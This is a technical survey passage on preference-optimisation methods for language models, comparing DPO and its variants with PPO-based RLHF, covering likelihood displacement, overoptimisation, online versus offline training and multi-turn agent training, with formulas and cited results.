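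The loss itself can't separate good displacement from bad. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the DPO loss follows equally well from a second objective, whose penalty covers only the set $S$ of answers in the dataset:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta \sum_{y \in S} \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

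Each term in the sum is negative when an answer is less likely than under the reference policy, so this objective rewards making stored answers less likely. Suppose again that only A and B are in the data and that C is as good as A. The usual RLHF objective gives C a probability of 0.25. The second objective gives C 0.78 and cuts A from 0.5 under the reference policy to 0.18. Under both objectives, A is 4.53 times as likely as B, so the DPO loss is the same.

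### Adding a term or removing pairs

The simplest remedy adds a supervised term that rewards the policy for giving the preferred answer a high probability. Another, DPO-Positive, penalises the policy only when that probability falls below its reference level. Im and colleagues instead penalise changes in the pair's total probability:

$$\lambda \left( \log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \right)^2$$

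The bars mean that the probabilities are geometric means per token, so that long answers don't vanish from the sum.

The three-answer example shows how these terms differ. Many policies minimise the DPO loss for A and B, and adding a term with a very small weight selects one of them:

| Added term | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of preferred answers | 0.819 | 0.181 | 0.000 |
| Penalty on changes in the pair's total | 0.655 | 0.145 | 0.200 |
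| KL penalty on fresh samples (HyPO) | 0.643 | 0.142 | 0.215 |

The likelihood term removes C, which is the safest choice if C is harmful. The other two keep C close to its reference probability of 0.2. None reaches the optimal probability of 0.471, because the data contain no evidence that C is good.

Im and colleagues report that their penalty gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks. The likelihood of the preferred answers also stayed roughly the same throughout training.

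Another approach is to remove the pairs that cause the trouble. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden vectors at every position of the preferred answer to get $H_w$, do the same for the rejected answer to get $H_l$, and compute

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. Across subsets of a standard preference dataset, preferred answers lost more probability where the score was higher. Edit distance, which counts differences in the text, did not predict the losses.

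In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. This raised refusal rates more than training on the full dataset with an added likelihood term. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more. DPO also worked without filtering when the pairs came from a varied set of other models and had human labels. Sampling pairs from the model itself doesn't guarantee useful contrasts if the model nearly always gives the same kind of answer.

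Discarding 85% or more of the data is a serious drawback, and later work questions whether it is necessary. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps difficult pairs and trains in a planned order, called a curriculum. Its method, MixDPO, outperformed both DPO-Positive and DPO with a likelihood term on Llama 3 8B. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also keeps the pairs, but weakens the push against a rejected answer depending on the pair's current probabilities. No remedy has become standard. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for DPO and its variants. It proposes replacing the usual gradient steps with a search for parameter changes that make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

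### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Online methods overoptimise by exploiting errors in the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller reward models, and PPO then trained policies against the smaller models. The gold score first rose and then fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

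$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

which peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave a higher peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still be overoptimised in the same way. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' formula fitted them well. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest models deteriorated soonest. IPO declined less than the other two methods, and little or not at all at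 6.9 billion parameters.

The two experiments measure quality differently, so we can't use them to judge which family overoptimises more, but the mechanisms differ. In RLHF, when the policy samples an answer that the reward model overrates, training makes the policy more likely to repeat it. But these bad answers appear during training, so developers can inspect them, have people label them and retrain the reward model.

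In DPO, the policy serves as its own reward model, so an error in the implicit reward of an unseen answer is also an error in the probability of that answer. Developers don't see the error because training never generates the answer. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs was clearly related to the win rate. Developers therefore have to generate and judge answers from several checkpoints to know when to stop training.

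One remedy is pessimism, which means assuming that an answer with little data behind it may be worse than it looks. In theory, the data then need to cover only the answers the best policy would give. Song and colleagues note that the known algorithm with this guarantee needs too much computation for language models, and that a KL penalty alone is too weak to have the same effect.

A version that takes less computation, χPO, adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. Let $\rho$ be the policy's probability of an answer divided by the reference policy's. DPO's implicit reward is $\beta \log \rho$, and χPO's is $\beta(\rho + \log \rho)$. If we ignore the normalising constant, an error that adds $10\beta$ to an answer's reward can raise $\rho$ from 1 to about 22,000 under DPO but only to about 9 under χPO.

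Pipano and colleagues designed another loss, SquaredPO, to resist displacement. Its implicit reward is $\beta \log \rho / \rho$, so if an answer becomes half as likely, the effective $\beta$ for that answer doubles. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries with each loss and measured win rates against the untrained model, in percent:

| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
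|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first training pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. Both alternatives to DPO prevented most of the damage from long training, but no method improved much on the untrained model. After only one pass, DPO was at least as good as the alternatives.

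### When the labels are unanimous

When one answer wins every comparison with another, DPO puts no limit on how far it raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. This does harm even when no answers are missing from the data. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), who designed IPO to fix the problem, point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$.

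Collecting a few more labels per pair may not prevent this. If 80% of people prefer the first answer, three independent labellers will still all choose it about 51% of the time.

Azar and colleagues tested this with three answers, comparing each pair once. The first answer beat both others, and the second beat the third. DPO learned to always give the first answer at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when $\beta$ was large. With only two answers, a uniform reference policy and unanimous preferences, IPO's optimal probability for the winner is $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$. This probability is 0.62 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.99 at $\beta = 0.1$, whereas DPO's is 1 in both cases.

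RLHF starts from the same labels and the same Bradley–Terry loss, so in principle it has the same problem. Azar and colleagues argue that it avoids the problem because developers regularise the reward model, which never fits the labels perfectly. Suppose the trained reward model scores the preferred answer 3 points above the other. The KL penalty then works normally, and the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by 20 at $\beta = 1$ and by 2.7 at $\beta = 3$. DPO has no separate stage at which to freeze the reward. Stopping early limits the gap between the answers, but the stopping point then controls how far the policy moves from the reference model, which $\beta$ was supposed to control.

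IPO fixes only this fault. Song and colleagues prove that it needs global coverage, as DPO does, and Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO too.

Suppose the reference policy already matches human preferences on some prompts and does badly on others. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, if DPO or IPO improves the policy on the bad prompts, the policy must get worse on the good ones. Both losses start from a gap of zero on every pair, and with almost any set of labels, moving away from zero lowers the loss. Fresh samples would not solve this, because the optimal policy for the RLHF objective also differs from the reference policy on every prompt whose answers have unequal rewards.

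## Online and offline training compared

Online training usually gives better policies than offline training on the same preference pairs, and it isn't obvious why. The reward model used in online training learns from those pairs, so it can't hold more information about people's preferences than the pairs contain. This follows from the data processing inequality in information theory, which states that no computation on a dataset can add information about whatever produced the data. The answers that the policy samples later are scored by the reward model and add no new human labels.

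This puzzle does not arise in ordinary reinforcement learning. A program that learns a game by playing it gets a true score for every new move, so playing gives it new information.

### One loss, two sources of answers

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of sampling by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. The offline runs used answers from a fixed dataset. In the online runs, the current policy generated both answers in each pair, and a preference model (a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer) picked the winner.

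As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large model stood in for human judges. This "golden" preference model, with 11 billion parameters, relabelled the dataset, and the offline policies trained on the relabelled pairs. For the online runs, a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs and then labelled the new samples. Both the smaller model and the policies had 770 million parameters. Finally, the golden model compared each policy's answers with those of a strong fixed policy.

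Tang and colleagues compared online and offline policies at equal KL divergence from the supervised model on four datasets: Reddit summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena. Both online and offline, win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. At the same divergence the online policies generally won more often, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The lead was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. Poor tuning of the offline runs probably doesn't explain the lead, since Tang and colleagues searched over learning rates, penalty strengths and run lengths offline but used a single setting online. However, the comparison doesn't equalize compute, because the online runs also required sampling and training the preference model.

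### The same data in a different order

Online training may outperform offline training because the policy's own samples cover a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset does. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair from an online run, then training offline on the same pairs in shuffled order. Without the shuffling, the offline run would repeat the online run exactly, apart from numerical noise, because the starting point, the loss and the data would all be the same.

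The shuffled file contains the same prompts, answers and labels as the online run. Training on it came close to the online result on Chatbot Arena, but on the other three datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training, so coverage alone can't explain most of the gap. Performance stayed level under light shuffling and dropped sharply under heavier shuffling, so the samples can be slightly stale as long as they come from a policy similar to the current one.

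They also tested whether offline training did worse simply because its answers were poor. They had the final online policy write both answers in every pair and the golden model label them. Offline training on these much better answers, starting from the supervised model, improved the policy only slightly.

The IPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so it can fall while the policy still almost never generates either of them. Pairs worked better when one answer came from the supervised model and the other from an online policy after 800 training steps. The original dataset was also hard to beat. The supervised model had been fine-tuned on its answers, so they resembled the model's own samples. Offline data seem to help most when they are nearly on-policy at the start of training.

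### Better classifiers that write worse

DPO and IPO train a policy to classify pairs, so a third explanation is that the policy classifies them poorly. This is partly true. The preference models reached 70–90% accuracy on their training pairs, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%, so online training learned from a more accurate classifier.

Policies that ranked pairs of responses more accurately did not write better responses. The offline policies ranked 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. The online policies ranked slightly under half correctly, no better than guessing, but their responses won more comparisons. Among the offline checkpoints, accuracy had little relation to win rate.

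The online policies classify answer pairs poorly because their training data keep changing. An offline policy learns to classify the same pairs throughout training. Once an online policy begins to separate its current pairs, it also begins to write different answers, so it trains only briefly on any one set. Each step still moves probability towards the better of two answers that the policy might actually give. Offline training acted less directly on the answers the policy would give. Preferred answers became less likely in every run, most steeply in the offline ones.

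No policy, online or offline, ranked its own samples significantly better than chance. An optimal policy's implicit reward would rank them correctly, so all of these policies were probably far from optimal.

### Other losses and larger models

Tang and colleagues then replaced IPO with a loss that imitates the better of two answers. Online training still did better than offline training, except, again, on Chatbot Arena. But this time, training on the shuffled file did about as well as online training. So the order of the data seems to matter mainly for losses that contrast two answers. Imitation raises the probability of a good answer whenever it appears in the data, even if the policy would never have generated it.

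The last test used policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online and offline training shrank slowly with size. The gap between online training and training on the shuffled file shrank faster on two of the three datasets, so coverage may account for more of the difference in large models. These models are small by current standards, and producing the shuffled file requires doing the online run first.

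### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues proved that DPO and RLHF share an optimum under ideal conditions. The proof assumes that the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can express the same set of reward functions. Fitting the reward model picks the function in that set that best predicts people's choices. DPO searches the same set with the same loss, so it picks the same function. The reinforcement learning step in RLHF then looks for the best policy under that function, which DPO has already found.

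The theorem holds for any number of preference pairs, however well they cover the possible answers. If the pairs don't determine an answer's reward, it is undetermined for both methods.

Swamy and colleagues tested whether the equivalence holds in practice by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO in every run. They trained the reward model on the same preference pairs as the policy, starting from the same supervised checkpoint with one linear layer added. For the online runs, they sampled 25 summaries per post from the starting policy, paired the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest, and ran DPO on those pairs with the same settings. They sampled only once, so the data was slightly out of date after the first update.

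Even so, the online policies' win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, was 10 to 12 points higher, and the lead stayed roughly constant with smaller fractions of the preference data. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO. It helped more than a second pass through the original pairs did, and it used no new human labels.

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations and found each of them insufficient:

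- **Weaker regularisation offline.** All their runs used the same kind of penalty. HyPO's extra penalty also leaves part of the gap.
- **Easier optimisation with more samples.** They nearly tripled the number of prompts in the online stage, and the win rate barely moved.
- **Better use of varied data by reward models.** They built a narrower dataset in which the supervised model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy.
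- **Better generalisation by reward models.** Their reward models did pick better summaries from new samples than DPO's implicit reward did. They were also more accurate on held-out pairs from the original distribution, and it remained unclear why two networks with the same starting point and data should differ there.

Their own explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. A policy has to know, at every token, how well the rest of the answer is likely to go. Shi and colleagues write the optimal policy token by token. It multiplies the reference policy's probability for each token by $\exp(q^*/\beta)$ and rescales, where

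$$q^*(y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big]$$

The expectation is over the ways the reference policy might finish the answer. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the reward is 2 if the second is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the first. A reward model has to learn only that one rule. Now suppose the reference policy gets the second token right 50% of the time after opening with P and 10% of the time after opening with Q. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy raises those chances to 88% and 45%. It also raises the ratio of P's probability to Q's by a factor of 2.6. All three adjustments depend on the reference policy's probabilities, and a real answer requires many more of them because it has hundreds of tokens.

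A reward model can therefore learn a fairly simple rule from limited data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, whereas DPO searches all the policies the network can represent. Swamy and colleagues note that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them.

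They also predicted that the online advantage would vanish when judging a summary is no easier than writing one. When summaries were only two words long, online DPO improved on offline DPO by at most about 1 point. In a second test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. Judging then requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online DPO gave no improvement in this test.

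Both results fit the hypothesis, but other explanations fit them too. There are few possible two-word summaries, so the offline pairs may already cover the important ones. A reward model that isn't given the human summary will predict ROUGE-L poorly, which would make online training useless under almost any theory.

### Fresh samples or a simpler judge?

The two papers disagree about the role of on-policy samples. Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling is itself essential. Swamy and colleagues object that the samples' labels come from a reward model trained on the old data. In principle, someone with that reward model and unlimited computing power could compute the optimal policy without sampling.

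Each paper has a result that the other's explanation doesn't cover. Tang and colleagues' shuffled file contained all the preference model's judgements, so a simpler judge should have helped there too, yet offline training on the file fell well short on three datasets. In the two-word and ROUGE-L tests, the samples were as fresh as in the other experiments but gave almost no benefit. Most plausibly, online training needs both a judge that captures something the policy hasn't learned and answers close to what the policy currently generates.

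The data processing inequality limits only what an ideal learner could extract from the pairs, so it doesn't rule this out. A real policy takes a few thousand gradient steps, and the order and choice of examples can greatly affect the result.

One experiment by Swamy and colleagues supports this reading. When the supervised model had written all the offline pairs, a round of online DPO starting from that model only matched offline DPO. Both runs trained on samples from the same policy and differed only in the source of the labels. Online DPO regained its advantage when the samples came from the improved policy.

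### When a model is too weak to represent the answer

The theorem's conditions may fail, and Shi and colleagues work out which method then has the advantage. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so the only problem left is what each network can represent. The comparison is by true reward minus the KL penalty:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
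| **Policy can represent the optimum** | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy can't** | RLHF is at least as good, even against online DPO | Either can win |

In the lower left case, RLHF finds the true reward and then the best policy the network allows. DPO instead finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts people's choices, which may not be the best policy. The earlier example of a network forced to give A and B equal probabilities shows this problem. Training on fresh samples doesn't necessarily fix it, because online DPO still minimises a classification loss. In the upper right case, the reward model loses information that DPO would have used. If both networks are too weak in exactly the same way, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

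Small experiments with GPT-2-large matched this pattern. Shi and colleagues weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when the policy was weak and the reward model was perfect, while online DPO did better when the reward model was weak and the full policy was used.

A developer can't easily tell which case applies to a real model. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely to be the limitation, because $q^*$ is harder to represent than the reward. They also attribute DPO's win over PPO on film reviews in *Direct Preference Optimization* to a weak reward model. A weak reward model can't fully explain that result, since DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true reward.

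### PPO and DPO head to head

PPO and DPO differ in more than sampling, but comparing them directly better reflects the choice a developer faces. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on dialogue, safety and programming. It also tested iterative DPO. In each round, the latest policy generates new answers, a reward model or a set of tests labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs.

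In tests of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, average scores from a separate reward model were 0.532 for the supervised model, 0.611 for DPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.718 for PPO. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO won 42% of the time against DPO, lost 30% and tied the rest. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% and lost 28%.

The safety experiment shows how much DPO depends on the match between its data and its starting model. The starting model, trained on a general instruction dataset, gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. PPO raised this to 99.5%, but DPO raised it only to 55.4%. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers before DPO brought the figure to 71.8%. Removing pairs with two unsafe answers brought it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs with two safe answers brought it to 95.8% but made the answers much less helpful. Four rounds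 of iterative DPO, which trains on new samples, reached 99.9%, but the answers were still much less helpful than PPO's.

The gap was widest in programming, where tests gave nearly perfect feedback. These results show the percentage of problems solved by a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model. For each problem, the model has five attempts on APPS, while on CodeContests it writes 1,000 programs and submits ten.

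| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.6 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO | – | – | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

DPO's zero came after one pass through correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. The trained model wrote mostly meaningless code.

PPO's lead depended on careful tuning. With batches of 64 and no rescaling of advantages, PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, far fewer than the supervised model or iterative DPO. Rescaling the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference policy raised it to 44.4%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, even the tuned version did no better than supervised training.

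*Unpacking DPO and PPO* found a much smaller difference between DPO and PPO. Its experiments used a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, gave both methods the same labelled pairs, and averaged scores over 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, code, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model averaged 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
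| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Helpful and Harmless | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.3 better on safety, but 2.5 worse on truthfulness. Changing the data moved either method's score by up to 6.3 points, about nine times the average gap between the methods. With UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset with separate ratings for different aspects of each answer, DPO gained 4.2 points over the starting model and PPO gained 5.4, so DPO achieved most of PPO's improvement without sampling.

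Unlike DPO, PPO can benefit from a larger reward model and from prompts that have no labelled answers. A larger reward model with 70 billion parameters raised PPO's average on UltraFeedback from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through better arithmetic. With the same reward model and prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, accuracy on that test rose from 46% to 62%.

The gap between online and offline training probably depends on the task. A chat model trained on good preference pairs loses little by using DPO instead of an online method. The gap is probably larger in competitive programming, where the starting model rarely succeeds and the stored solutions can be very different from what it would write.

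### How fresh do the samples need to be?

DPO can also be trained online. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for DPO, IPO and SLiC by sampling two answers from the current policy at each step and using another language model to choose between them. In human evaluations, the online versions beat their offline counterparts about 66% of the time on average. This doesn't settle the original puzzle, because the judging model's choices added information that the stored labels lacked.

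The form of the judgement may also matter. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Direct Advantage Regression* that an AI judge's numerical scores agree with people more often than its pairwise choices do. Their method, which weights supervised fine-tuning by those scores, outperformed Guo and colleagues' method.

A model can improve somewhat without an outside judge. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* describes a method that ranks new samples by the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model and then runs DPO again. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose by more than 8% for every model tested. The method also corrects for answer length and mixes in older data, so the new samples may not account for the whole gain.

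Online DPO with two fresh samples is close to RLOO with two samples. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the online DPO loss, which treats the sampling policy as fixed in the gradient. The updates then have the forms compared earlier and differ only in their weights. RLOO's weight grows in proportion to the difference in reward, while DPO's passes through σ and levels off. If the two implicit rewards are equal, raising the reward difference from 0.4 to 4 multiplies RLOO's weight by ten but DPO's by only about five. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, RLHF's advantage over online DPO likewise grew when they scaled up the rewards.

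Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how often the samples need refreshing. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and, every $s$ steps, copied the current weights to the model that generates answers. Training is fully online when $s = 1$ and offline when the weights are never copied. They call anything in between semi-online training, which usually refreshes the samples much more often than iterative DPO does.

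They trained separate models for mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and for general instructions, where an existing reward model scored them. Scores are in percent:

| Generating model updated | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
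| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Every step (online DPO) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, every step | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved roughly half of online DPO's improvement on all four benchmarks. In mathematics, updating the generating model every 100 steps achieved the full improvement. But in instruction following, updating every 100 steps made training unstable, possibly because the training set was so small that 100 steps meant about three passes through it. Updating every 10 steps still scored visibly below online DPO on Arena-Hard.

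DPO and GRPO performed about equally well when both had fresh samples, which suggests that the sampling matters more than the choice between these two losses. This result also fits Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling is harmless. Semi-online training is also easier to organise, because separate machines can generate all the answers for an interval in parallel.

Training on fresh samples seems to reduce DPO's known tendency to make chosen answers less likely. Lanchantin and colleagues added a term to keep those answers likely and saw no benefit, because the answers weren't losing much probability anyway. In mathematics, answers could still collapse to very short ones if the reference policy stayed fixed while the trained policy changed. With the learned reward model, answers tended to grow longer because the model gave higher scores to longer answers.

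Lanchantin and colleagues' results look more favorable to repeated DPO than Xu and colleagues' programming results, perhaps partly because the two groups built their preference pairs differently. When the Code Llama model failed to produce a correct program, Xu and colleagues used a stored solution as the preferred answer. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such prompts, so both answers in every pair came from a recent version of the policy. The tasks and models also differed, so we can't tell from these experiments how much the choice of pairs mattered.

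### DPO first, online RL later

Developers can use different methods at different stages of training. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent systems increasingly combine supervised examples, preference optimisation and online reinforcement learning in stages. The developers of Tülu 3, an open family of models, used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then online reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

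Stored answers can include behaviour that a model would rarely produce by itself, and training on them with DPO takes little compute. Online training then targets the mistakes the model actually makes. It works only if the model succeeds at least occasionally, and the earlier stages make success more common. Swamy and colleagues' summarisation results also support this order, because online training continued to improve a policy after offline DPO.

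The order of the tasks can matter as much as the order of the methods. Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO to train a model on general instructions and mathematics, in both orders. When mathematics came second, the model scored 54.7% on Math500 and still followed instructions well. When instructions came second, they cut the Math500 score from 58.7% to 33.3%, below the starting model's 47.4%. Mixing both prompt types in every batch gave 57.3%, with somewhat lower instruction-following scores than either sequence.

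## Why environment feedback breaks the DPO derivation

DPO's derivation assumes a single answer that the model writes from beginning to end. An agent's trajectory also contains text from outside the model, such as search results, error messages or a user's replies. If that text is at all random, the trajectory's reward depends partly on luck, and DPO attributes the effect of that luck to the model's actions. A stored trajectory also doesn't show how the environment would have responded to a different action.

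### Turns, replies and states

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, set out the problem for models that solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. An episode starts with a prompt, the state $s_0$. At turn $t$ the model reads the state $s_t$ and writes an action $a_t$, such as some reasoning followed by code. The environment returns an observation $o_t$, such as the code's output. The next state is everything so far:

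$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

The episode ends with the model's last action, so a trajectory of $T$ turns is $\tau = (s_0, a_0, o_0, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{T-1})$. Each action receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, which is often zero until the final answer. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same framework for programming, with compiler output and test results as observations. Its preference pairs consist of whole trajectories, and a trajectory whose final code passes the unit tests is always preferred to one whose final code fails.

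The objective is the usual one, with the KL penalty charged at every turn:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left( r(s_t,a_t) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \right)\right]$$

### Which tokens the model is responsible for

A language model can compute a probability for any text, including a tool's output. But the model didn't choose that output. The probability that the environment replies with $o_t$ is the same whichever policy is acting, so it cancels when we compare the two policies' probabilities of a trajectory, much as it dropped out of the policy gradient:

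$$\log \frac{p_{\pi}(\tau)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The training code should therefore mask the observation tokens, meaning it leaves them out of the loss. These tokens remain in the context for the model's later actions. Xiong and colleagues mask them with a special label that the loss function ignores, and *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) also computes its DPO loss on action tokens only.

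Suppose a trajectory contains 300 tokens from the model and 3,000 from its tools. Without masking, about 91% of the terms in the log-ratio would come from text the model didn't write. DPO would train the model to assign higher probability to the tool output in preferred trajectories and lower probability to the output in rejected ones. Xiong and colleagues found that unmasked training generally gave worse results. They point out that badly written code can return long, strange error messages, and that learning to predict those can damage a model's reasoning.

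### The total reward of a trajectory

Masking gives the correct log-ratio for a trajectory. We can check whether that log-ratio can replace the reward, as it does for single answers, by solving for the best policy backwards from the last turn.

Nothing follows the last action, so the last turn is a single-answer problem with $s_{T-1}$ as the prompt. The closed form behind DPO gives the best policy for that turn and the highest penalised reward it can achieve, which we call $V(s_{T-1})$. One turn earlier, an action is worth its own reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to:

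$$Q(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big], \qquad V(s_T) = 0$$

That makes the earlier turn a single-answer problem too, with $Q$ in place of the reward, and the same holds for every turn back to the first:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

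Together these are the soft Bellman equations, called "soft" because $V$ is a smoothed version of the highest $Q$. These $V$ and $Q$ describe the optimal policy and include its future KL penalties, unlike the values in the section on PPO.

Taking the logarithm of the policy formula and substituting for $Q$ gives the reward of one action:

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V(s_t) - \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big]$$

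Now add this up over all the turns. Every value after the first, $V(s_1)$, $V(s_2)$ and so on, comes in with a plus sign at its own turn, and the turn before subtracts its expected value. Collecting these in pairs leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) = V(s_0) + \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Big( V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big] \Big)$$

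Xiong and colleagues derive the same decomposition. The value $V(s_0)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels within a preference pair, as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did for single answers. The log-ratios, with the observations masked, are the implicit reward. DPO's loss has no term for the last sum, which measures luck, or how much better or worse the environment's replies turned out than the average reply to the same actions.

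Each turn's luck averages zero, given the state and the action, but it can be large in any one trajectory. Xiong and colleagues show that, with probability at least 0.9, the size of the total is at most four times the square root of the summed variances, so luck accumulates like a random walk. If each of 25 replies shifts the expected reward up or down by about 0.2, the total shift is typically about 1, which is enough to change a 50% preference into a 73% one.

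### When the luck is zero

If the history fully determines each reply, as in plain text generation, the next state's value equals its expectation and the luck term vanishes. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an action. Its version of the identity has no luck term, and DPO's loss follows from it just as it does when the whole answer is one action.

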